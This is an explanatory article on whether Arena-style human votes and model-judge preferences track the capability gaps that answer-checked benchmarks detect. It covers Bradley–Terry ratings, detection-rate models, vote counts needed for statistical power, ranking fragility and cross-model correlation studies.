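# Do human and model preference judgements track the capability differences that benchmarks detect?

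## How preference ratings and benchmark scores are produced

People mainly compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two ways. One is to collect preference judgements, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, without needing a solution to check them against. The other is to use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a stated rule for scoring the answers, usually by comparing them with known solutions or running tests on them.

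Researchers build benchmarks to measure capability differences, meaning differences in how often two models get tasks of a given kind right. If one model solves 70 of 100 algebra problems and another solves 50, the scores show the gap directly. People's votes on the two models' answers may not reflect this gap, because some voters can't check algebra and others ask for something unrelated, such as a birthday poem. Developers still use votes to compare and improve models, so it matters whether votes reflect the differences that benchmarks detect. That depends first on how preference ratings and benchmark scores are produced.

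### From a prompt to a vote

The best-known collector of preference judgements is Arena, a public website. Researchers at UC Berkeley launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. It became a company in 2025 and took its present name in January 2026.

According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types in a question, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can ask follow-up questions or vote straight away for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or both bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast once the names are visible and votes from a separate mode in which visitors pick the two models themselves.

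Many voters don't pick a winner. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025 that Arena released. Voters chose the left answer in 34% of them and the right answer in 35%, called a tie in 17%, and rejected both answers in 15%.

The record of a vote contains the prompt, the two answers, the two models and the choice. It contains no correct answer, because nobody supplied one, and no reason for the choice. If one visitor preferred the left-hand answer about ice because it was shorter, and another because they caught a false statement about density in the right-hand answer, their votes would be recorded the same way. Each prompt also gets only one vote, as Fradkin and colleagues point out, so nobody else judges the same pair of answers.

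Arena then discards some of the votes it has collected, using filters described in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). One filter limits the number of votes kept for each of the most frequent prompts (the top 0.5%), which removes about 10% of all votes. Another removes conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for under 4% of votes. A third, in place since September 2025, excludes people whose voting looks statistically arbitrary. None of these filters involves checking whether the preferred answer was correct.

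### From votes to a rating

A model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which voters preferred its answer, depends on its opponents, so a model that has mostly faced weak ones looks strong. To account for differences in opponents, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the surviving votes. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this statistical method for paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their numbers.

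*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) gives the formula in its usual form, with the Greek letter zeta for a model's strength. The chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\zeta_A - \zeta_B)}}$$

Equal strengths give one half, and the chance climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead. Arena publishes these strengths on a scale familiar from chess, on which one unit of zeta comes to about 174 points. With R for the published rating, the same formula reads

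$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and ten to that power is about 0.562. The higher-rated model should therefore win 1/1.562, or 64%, of votes between the two. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%.

Fitting the ratings reverses this calculation. If one model has won 64 of its 100 meetings with another, the gap that makes this record most probable is 100 points. With hundreds of models, most pairs meet rarely or never, and a program searches for the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes together most probable. Models that have never met can then be compared through the opponents they share. Adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction, so a rating of 1,500 is meaningful only relative to other models' ratings.

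Preference ratings need a rule for handling ties. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran its own small voting site and fitted its ratings the way Arena does, counted a tie as half a win for each side and did the same with "both are bad". That is reasonable if the aim is to rank models, but it means that two excellent answers and two useless ones have the same effect on the ratings, even though voters marked them differently.

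Giving each model a single rating is also a convention. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 above C, the ratings imply that A beats C 76% of the time, whatever the topic. But A might be far better at programming and slightly worse at poems, and its rating will depend on how often visitors ask for each. Arena partly addresses this by publishing separate ratings for categories of prompt. Its category for software and IT services drew on 3,086,586 votes in November 2026.

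LMSYS, the research group that founded Arena, first ranked models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which it announced in the site's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Elo adjusts two players' scores after every game, and someone has to choose how far a single result moves them. Michigan Engineering (2025) singles out this setting as one way in which rankings come to depend on their implementation. Bradley–Terry uses all the votes at once, so their order does not matter. Chiang, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that Arena switched because the Bradley–Terry numbers are better for statistical estimation.

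Arena adds a model to its leaderboard only after the model has received at least 1,000 votes, and usually more (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). It uses each rating's confidence interval to work out the best and worst rank the model could plausibly hold. By default, Arena also applies style control, which estimates the ratings as if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

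On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, based on 9,241,799 votes. In January 2024 the site had 243,329 comparisons among 50 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the next model, which by the formula gives it an expected win rate of 51% against that model. It should beat the fifteenth-placed model, rated 1,493, only 55% of the time. On average, then, voters find the top models' answers nearly interchangeable. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model rated 1,305, should win about 22 of every 100 votes against the leader.

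Arena has nonetheless become an institution in the industry. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* (June 2026) that it had more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards and over 10 million monthly visitors. The company sells evaluations to AI developers, who can also test unreleased models on the site under code names and receive the conversations. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. This leaderboard uses behaviour such as file downloads and retries as well as stated preferences.

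### Letting a model cast the vote

Human votes are slow to gather, so developers who need to compare many versions of a model quickly usually use a model judge instead. This is a language model prompted to say which answer is better or to grade a single answer. The method is at least as old as Arena. The LMSYS launch post for Arena lists an earlier evaluation of the chatbot Vicuna, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 both wrote the questions and picked the winners.

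Research on preferences often uses three model-judged tests. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from writing to mathematics. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, most of them short. Arena-Hard began as 500 difficult prompts that its developers selected from Arena's traffic. The prompts in each test are fixed, so every model answers the same ones, unlike on Arena.

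The procedure is much the same across tests. The model under test answers every prompt, and a script pairs each answer with one from a baseline model, which is the same for every model tested. AlpacaEval's second version used GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, and the original Arena-Hard used an early GPT-4. The script inserts the prompt and both answers into a judging prompt, which contains instructions for the judge on what to weigh (typically helpfulness, accuracy and relevance) and how to phrase its verdict so that a program can extract it. Arena-Hard's judging prompt also instructs the judge to write its own answer first. The final score is a win rate against the baseline, or a number derived from one.

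Model judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first. Arena-Hard's script therefore runs each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and uses both verdicts. MT-Bench's script also swaps the answers when it compares pairs, but awards a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. If the judge picks the first answer on both runs, it has chosen a different model each time, so the result is a tie. AlpacaEval randomises the order, which evens out the effect over many prompts but doesn't remove it from any one of them. In MT-Bench's most common use, the judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10.

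Tests scored by a model judge are also called benchmarks and use fixed prompts, but their scores are preference judgements. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents the model judge as a cheap way to approximate human preferences. Early evidence for this came from LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, in which GPT-4's verdicts matched human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. That figure measures agreement with voters, so a mistake shared by the voters and the judge counts as a success.

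### Scoring against a known answer

A benchmark with known solutions scores each model without comparing it to other models, typically as the percentage of items it answered correctly. The rule for what counts as correct depends on the kind of task.

Benchmarks often test factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A question might ask which element attracts bonding electrons most strongly: (A) oxygen, (B) chlorine, (C) fluorine or (D) nitrogen. The evaluator instructs the model to finish with a letter, and a program finds that letter and compares it with the answer key, here C. Random guessing would score 25% on average. Some models favour a particular letter, so careful evaluators shuffle the options. Huang and colleagues ran each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond with eight different option orders.

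Mathematics benchmarks are usually scored by exact match. If the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, a program finds the model's final answer, which must be in a marked place, and checks whether it equals 400. Only the final answer counts, so a model that guesses 400 gets full marks, while one that reasons correctly but writes 401 at the end gets zero. The American competition AIME suits this method because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Where answers can be fractions or formulas, the program must also treat equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as equal. The 2026 AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves a model's score by more than three percentage points.

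Benchmarks can score code by running it. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The benchmark's designers write unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a correct program must give. For the list 1, 2, 3 the function should return 2, and for 3, 1, 3 it should return 1. A program that sorts the list from largest to smallest and returns the second item passes the first test but fails the second, where it returns 3. Benchmarks of this type commonly give credit only if the program passes every test. Nobody has to read the code, and a tangled program that works scores the same as a clear one.

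Exact match can't reliably grade answers that have many correct wordings. For example, "Marie Curie" and "It was Curie, in 1898" may both be right. Benchmarks with short written answers therefore often use a model as the grader. The model is given a reference answer, known to be correct, and only decides whether the submitted answer agrees with it. Nine of the 20 benchmarks that Huang and colleagues ran use a model judge in some way. These include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions with known answers, and Arena-Hard, where the judge sees only the prompt and the two answers. The label "model-judged" covers both, so a score with that label may reflect either correctness or preference.

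In each of the three invented items, the score depends only on a small part of the response: a letter, a number or the output of a program. The explanation around it can be clear, rude, padded or false without affecting the score. Michigan Engineering notes that accuracy leaderboards also don't assess how well a model produces varied content that has no single right answer.

This narrowness can also lower a model's score for reasons other than wrong answers. In *RSI Arena*, AI agents trained models from a common starting point, then retrained them after seeing how people had voted. Huang and colleagues measured benchmark performance on a scale from 0 for the starting model, which NVIDIA had pretrained on text but not yet turned into an assistant, to 100 for NVIDIA's own finished version. One retrained model dropped 18 points, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in a format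 the scoring programs could read.

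## What it means for preferences to track capability

The claim that preferences track capability can mean three things. One is that a preference ranking puts many models in roughly the same order as a benchmark does. Another is that when two models differ in capability, the more capable one wins more of the votes between them. The third is that a single voter, given a right answer and a wrong one, picks the right one. Evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the other two.

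A preference ranking can agree closely with a benchmark and still get the most important comparison wrong. Suppose six models score 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark, and voters rank them in the same order except that they put the 70% model first. Fourteen of the fifteen pairs are then in the right order, and the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.94. But a company that picks the top-rated model gets one that fails three times as often as the runner-up. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes the same problem in evaluating search systems, where adding systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation even if the judge can hardly separate the best few.

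Rankings can also agree when individual verdicts often differ. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model judges re-judge 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine models. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as the human voters did. But their agreement with the voters on individual comparisons was only 0.27 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Averaging over many comparisons cancels disagreements that favour no particular model, but not those that favour some models over others, and a third judge, GPT-6 Luna, matched the voters' order on only 21 of the 36 pairs.

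Han and Kim measured agreement with voters, who may be wrong. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) used mathematics problems with known answers and found a similar pattern. Model judges were wrong on about a fifth of individual comparisons, yet they consistently ranked the models being compared by how well those models solved the problems.

### A simple model of voting

The following illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Suppose that every prompt has a right answer. Let $q_A$ be the share of prompts that only model A gets right, and $q_B$ the share that only model B gets right. Prompts in either group are discordant. The detection rate, $d$, is the share of discordant prompts on which the voter notices which answer is wrong and picks the other. On all other prompts, the voter chooses on style, meaning length,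 tone, formatting and anything else unrelated to correctness. B wins a share $s$ of those votes.

A collects votes from two sources. It wins $d q_A$ of all votes because voters notice B's errors. Noticed errors by either model settle $d(q_A + q_B)$ of the votes, which leaves $1 - d(q_A + q_B)$ to style, and A wins a share $1 - s$ of these. Its win rate is therefore

$$W_A = d\,q_A + [1 - d(q_A + q_B)](1 - s)$$

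Suppose A answers 90% of prompts correctly, B answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only A is right on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of prompts, and only B is right on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. On the remaining 66%, both are right or both are wrong.

If style favours neither model and voters notice every error, A wins only 0.27 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 60% of the votes, a lead of 70 rating points, despite making a third as many errors as the other model. If voters notice 30% of the errors, A wins 0.081 + 0.898 × 0.5 = 53%, a lead of 21 points. That lead is small for such a large difference in accuracy, but not by leaderboard standards. In Arena's ranking for 16–22 November 2026, only 26 points separated first place from tenth, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary.

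Now suppose B has the more attractive style and wins 60% of the votes not decided by a noticed error. If voters notice 30% of errors, A wins only 0.081 + 0.898 × 0.4 = 44% of votes, which puts B, the less accurate model, 42 Elo points ahead. A leads only if voters notice more than about 75% of errors.

When style is neutral, the formula shrinks to

$$W_A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d\,(q_A - q_B)$$

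The better model's share of the vote exceeds 50% by half the difference in accuracy, multiplied by the rate at which voters detect errors. Any detection rate above zero therefore gives the better model a majority. If the rate is the same for every pair of models, enough votes will rank any number of them perfectly, even if voters miss nine errors in ten. At that 10% detection rate, a voter choosing between a right answer and a wrong one picks the right one just 55% of the time (10% by noticing the error, plus half of the other 90% by luck).

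Conversely, voters who catch every error can still prefer the weaker model, because the two models are equally correct on two-thirds of the prompts. In the example, B takes the lead if its style wins more than about 65% of the votes on those prompts.

Some of the model's simplifications hardly affect A's win rate. For example, it treats errors as independent, although real models tend to fail on the same hard questions. If B were right only where A was also right, $q_A$ would be 20% and $q_B$ zero, but A would still win 60% or 53% with neutral style. Prompts without a right answer have a larger effect. If half of the visitors ask for birthday poems, $q_A$ and $q_B$ both halve, and the 53% becomes 51.5%. The values of $d$ and $s$ affect the win rate most, and researchers have to measure them for the voters and tasks at hand.

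### What votes alone cannot separate

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) generalizes this problem. It models the log-odds of a vote as a default tendency plus the product of the true difference in quality and the voter's attention to it. Attention corresponds to the detection rate, and the default covers style and the order of the answers. A comparison may be "hard because close", when the answers are about equally good, or "hard because hidden", when one is much better but the voter can't easily see why. Both give a win rate near 50%. Xing proves that win rates alone can't separate quality, attention and defaults, so collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't settle which explanation is right.

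Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most voters prefer the better model in every pair. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three models and C is the worst. A beats B in 60% of votes and C in 60%, while B beats C in 88%, because C's faults are easy to see beside B's answers and hard to see beside A's. If each pair is compared 100 times, A wins 120 votes in total and B wins 128. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks models by total wins when all pairs are compared equally often, so it ranks B above A.

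Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between closely related models are more lopsided than a single rating per model predicts. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. The direct votes put the models 105 rating points apart, compared with 73 from the indirect evidence.

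Bakshi and colleagues point out that an explanation based only on attention predicts closer votes between models that are hard to tell apart, whereas votes between near-copies are more lopsided. Their explanation is that voters compare two similar answers on the few details that differ. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the overall ranking can be sound even when the odds it implies for a particular pair are inaccurate. A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should look at votes between those two.

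### How many votes it takes

A real lead can also go unnoticed because a study has too few votes. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, and they call a lead significant if chance would produce one at least that large, in either direction, in under 5% of studies of evenly matched models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation for the number of votes:

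$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, $\alpha$ is the significance level and $1 - \beta$ is the power. For 5% significance and 80% power, the two $z$ values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting a win rate of 60% ($\delta = 0.10$) takes about 200 votes, and detecting one of 53% takes about 2,200. When style favours neither model, the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the detection rate, so cutting that rate from 100% to 30% multiplies the number by about eleven. Xing derives the same scaling for attention.

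For models that are right on 90% and 70% of prompts, the formulas give:

| Errors noticed | B's share of votes decided by style | A's win rate | A's rating lead | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 60% | 70 | about 200 |
| 30% | 50% | 53% | 21 | about 2,200 |
| 100% | 60% | 53.4% | 24 | about 1,700 |
| 30% | 60% | 44% | −42 | about 550 |

In the last row, 550 votes are enough to establish firmly that voters prefer the worse model. More votes reduce noise but not bias. Han and Kim found both effects with their model judges, taking the overall human verdict on each pair as the standard. On 23 pairs with a clear human preference, Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite each reproduced that preference reliably on 22 with 25 judgements per pair. Human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed to reproduce the human preference on 16 pairs at any sample size tested,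 up to 100 judgements.

Lee's formula counts only votes that pick a winner, and about 36% of the Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) did not. At that rate, a study that needs 2,200 decisive votes has to collect about 3,400 votes in total. If half of the prompts are requests for poems, the win rate falls to 51.5% and the study needs about 8,700 decisive votes.

Lee measured the leads on Arena using 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. Most were easy to detect. The median pair was 32 percentage points from an even split, a lead that takes 26 votes to detect at Lee's stricter standard of 90% power. This partly reflects which pairs qualified, since comparisons with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. Six of the pairs (17.6%) were within 10 points of even, and the median win rate among those would take about 500 votes to detect.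 If a model wins 56% of a small pilot, detecting a lead of that size takes about 731 votes.

Results can still be close when voters see the program run. On BigCodeArena, a voting site that runs the code, 41% of the comparisons were within 10 points of even. Lee also argues that fixed, structured prompts make differences easier to detect, because win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. The size of the leads supports this less, since the median distance from even across 15 pairs on MT-Bench was 28.5 points, slightly less than on Arena.

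Arena's overall ratings draw on many more votes than any single pairing does, because results against every opponent count. In early September 2026, IT之家 listed the leader at 1,507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes and the runner-up at 1,505 ± 4 from 72,099. These margins are small enough to detect a lead of 21 points but not one of 2. A shortage of votes is a bigger problem for a developer's own tests, direct comparisons of two versions, and new models.

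Scoring answers against known solutions takes much less data when the gap is large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the equivalent formula for two models that answer the same questions. By that formula, the example needs about 60 questions, compared with 200 votes from perfect voters and 2,200 from voters who notice 30% of errors. Even with perfect voters, voting takes more data because votes are effectively random when both models are right or both are wrong, whereas a benchmark records no difference on those prompts.

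Benchmarks can also have too little data to detect a small gap. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, detecting a gap of three percentage points takes about 970 questions. A test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, can reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more, or 7.5 if each model answers every question ten times. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't statistically significant.

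### When two votes decide first place

The order near the top of a leaderboard can depend on a handful of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) from MIT and IBM looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model comes first. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so their program estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the ratings to confirm that the order has changed.

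Removing just two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second to first, past another version of GPT-4. It had lost both to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these weigh heavily in a Bradley–Terry fit because each result's influence depends on how far it departs from the prediction. A loss to an equally rated model departs by 0.5, and a loss to a model that should lose 95% of the time departs by 0.95.

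Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) that some of the influential voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention. Replacing people with a model judge didn't clearly help. In an Arena dataset judged by a model, removing nine of 49,938 verdicts changed the leader. MT-Bench, which used expert human voters, was much more robust, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues credit the experts and the carefully written questions, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely.

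The result is less serious for Arena than it sounds, because the program deliberately picks the votes that most affect the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The same test on 109,892 NBA basketball games changed the top team after removing 17 of them, even though basketball scores are not a matter of taste. The test shows that first and second place were practically tied, so a buyer shouldn't pay extra for the top spot. It gives no reason to doubt that either version of GPT-4 was better than the model in 43rd place.

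### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal ability

Suppose a study collects 200 votes on the two models in the example, where style favors neither model and voters notice 30% of errors. A's true win rate is 53%, so the study has only about a 14% chance of finding a significant lead. It will most likely report no significant difference, even though one model makes three times as many mistakes as the other.

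Such a study establishes little because its confidence interval is wide. If A wins 106 of the 200 votes, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 60%. A could be anywhere from 27 rating points behind to 70 ahead, and 70 is the lead that perfect voters would give it. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains to biologists, who make the same mistake, that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it. Lee advises reporting such a comparison as underpowered.

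Showing that two models are about equally preferred takes a different procedure, called an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual version. The researcher first decides on the smallest difference that would matter, say three percentage points of win rate. The researcher then runs two tests, one to rule out a win rate of 47% or lower and the other to rule out a win rate of 53% or higher. The models can be called equivalent for practical purposes only if both tests succeed. If the models really are evenly matched, the procedure needs about 2,400 decisive votes for 80% power.

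Even a successful equivalence test would show only that voters like the two models' answers equally. If voters still notice 30% of errors, and B's style wins 53.3% of the votes not decided by a noticed error, the two models tie at 50% however many people vote, even though A gets 90% of the prompts right and B gets 70%. To distinguish this tie from equal ability, someone has to check the answers against known solutions or measure how often voters notice errors.

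## How closely preference rankings and benchmarks agree across models

Researchers can test whether preferences track capability by ranking the same models by preference and by benchmark score, then comparing the two rankings. Such studies have found anything from near-perfect agreement to none, depending largely on which models they included.

### Models of different sizes

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, found that human preferences and benchmark scores agreed closely across four chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family. The models have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns in training. Meta trained all four in much the same way. Paid annotators compared the models' answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in 11,291 comparisons on single prompts and 2,081 on longer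 conversations. At least three people judged each comparison on a seven-point scale. The researchers also ran the four models on 160 benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, reading, reasoning and code.

Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, had one of the strongest correlations, as did several subjects, including nutrition and sociology, from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. But models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings for safety and for prompts that try to provoke harmful or dishonest answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests are poor. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering had little relation to most benchmarks, which is surprising because some benchmarks consist of open questions.

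This is good evidence that a more capable model wins more votes when little else differs. Models from one family probably answer in a similar tone and format, so style should favour none of them. In the voting model described earlier, any detection rate above zero then ranks them correctly.

Four models are too few to support a much stronger conclusion, because two unrelated rankings of four models match perfectly one time in 24. The 160 benchmarks also don't amount to 160 separate pieces of evidence, because nearly all the scores rise with model size. The electricity needed to run each model rises with size too, so it would correlate with the ratings just as well. The high correlation for nutrition questions therefore doesn't show that annotators noticed mistakes about nutrition.

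Schaeffer and colleagues report that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, but with only four models, there could never be more than three. They also predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using formulas fitted to the other three models, and the predictions came close. However, with about 150 scores and only three models to fit, many different formulas would fit perfectly, and Schaeffer and colleagues caution against reading much into the result.

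Arena's leaderboard provides a larger check of the same kind. On 22 November 2026, it ranked six chat models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family 339th, 341st, 357th, 362nd, 391st and 413th. That is their order of size, from 110 billion parameters down to 4 billion, and a random ordering would match it one time in 720. Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 70, 13 and 7 billion parameters also ranked in order of size, at 378th, 394th and 411th. Larger models in a family generally score higher on benchmarks, so anonymous visitors asking their own questions produced the order that a benchmark would give.

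### Leading models from different developers

Comparisons across companies are a harder test because developers differ in how they train models to write. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared the scores of eight leading models of the time on four evaluations. LiveBench and HELM score answers against known solutions, Arena uses human votes, and Arena-Hard uses a model judge. The table gives the correlations they found, where 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The intervals come from the standard formula for a correlation among eight models.

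| Evaluations compared | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that preference tests don't track established benchmarks. The correlations fit that conclusion, since the benchmarks' rankings correlate best with each other and the model judge's ranking correlates best with the human voters'. But the intervals are so wide that the true correlation between Arena and HELM could be close to zero or above 0.9. The voters' ranking also correlated better with the two benchmarks than the model judge's did, so the table is weaker evidence against Arena than against Arena-Hard.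 Some of the agreement between Arena and Arena-Hard may come from shared prompts, because Arena-Hard's prompts were taken from Arena's traffic.

Benchmarks don't agree perfectly with each other either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Arena's correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 are about the same as those between benchmarks in different categories, although Epoch AI used other models and a slightly different measure. Arena's 0.65 correlation with LiveBench is low only compared with LiveBench's unusually close agreement with HELM.

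### Ten models from one base

*RSI Arena*, the experiment in which AI agents trained models, removed another difference by starting every model from the same base. In its first stage, from 29 September to 5 October 2026, Huang and colleagues had ten agents, each run by a different frontier model, turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. Each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of processor time and $300 to spend on calls to its own frontier model. Huang and colleagues gave the agents no benchmark to aim for, and told them that the results would be evaluated by people and on unseen tests. All ten agents trained their models on public examples of instructions and answers, and six then used preference optimisation.

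The ten models shared a base, so they had learned from the same text before the agents trained them to answer. Their differences came mostly from that later training, which makes this a demanding test of whether votes follow benchmark scores.

Huang and colleagues ran 16 capability benchmarks and four safety benchmarks. For their summary score, they measured how far a model had moved from the base model's score toward that of NVIDIA's own assistant, then took the median over the 12 capability benchmarks on which that assistant led the base model by more than ten points.

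The votes came from a four-day blind comparison, held online and at COLM 2026, a research conference on language models. Visitors mostly asked for analysis, explanations, facts, advice and help with mathematics. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed checks such as whether the voter had enough time to read both answers. The ratings use only the 795 of these votes where the models couldn't search the web.

| Agent that trained the model | Benchmark progress | Rating with style control |
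|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 887 |
| None (NVIDIA's own assistant) | 100% | 1,094 |

Across the ten agents' models, the rank correlation between benchmark progress and human rating was 0.73, or 0.72 with style control. With ten models, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation stronger than about 0.65 in either direction, so the overall agreement is probably real. However, the data are consistent with a correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

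The individual benchmarks varied much more:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat requests, scored by a model judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat prompts, scored by a model judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.77 |
| BBEH | Difficult reasoning | 0.75 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
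| HMMT | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

WildBench and Arena-Hard agree most closely with the human ratings, but their scores are themselves preference judgements. WildBench also takes its requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that supplied many of the ready-made questions visitors could choose. The results for SciCode, GPQA Diamond and BBEH are better evidence about capability, because these tests have known solutions. But the typical length of a model's answers correlated with its rating at 0.78, about as strongly as scores on those three tests did. Ten models are too few to tell whether voters were responding to better answers or longer ones.

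The low correlations for mathematics are uncertain too. A sample this small could give the 0.10 measured for AIME even if the true correlation were nearly 0.7, and AIME has only 30 problems. Still, AIME scores correlate less with voters' preferences than WildBench scores do, since the plausible ranges for the two correlations don't overlap.

The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 shows how such a gap can arise. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2026, far above the 21.7% of NVIDIA's assistant, which answered without extended reasoning. But voters ranked it eighth of the ten. Muse Spark 1.3 had trained it on long chains of reasoning, and on the benchmarks it could write up to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. The voting site allowed 2,048. In 8.6% of its answers there, the reasoning used up the limit and the site had to ask for a final answer. In those cases the site had cut off the reasoning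 that the model's mathematical ability depended on, so voters weren't overlooking that ability.

Reasoning at length before answering usually raises a model's scores on competition mathematics, but its effect on Arena rank varies by developer. Arena's leaderboard includes pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they reason this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rank 17 to 25 places higher with extended reasoning. In three pairs from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the reasoning versions rank 23 to 37 places lower. A gain in mathematics is therefore a poor predictor of whether voters will prefer a new version of a model.

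Voters can also rate two models equally when benchmarks clearly separate them. With style control, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra was level with NVIDIA's assistant, although it had closed only 76% of the typical gap and, on eight of the 12 benchmarks, no agent's model beat the assistant. This is partly because each agent's model took part in only about 150 of the rated comparisons, which by a rough calculation leaves a margin of error of about 50 points either way.

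### Why agreement weakens among similar models

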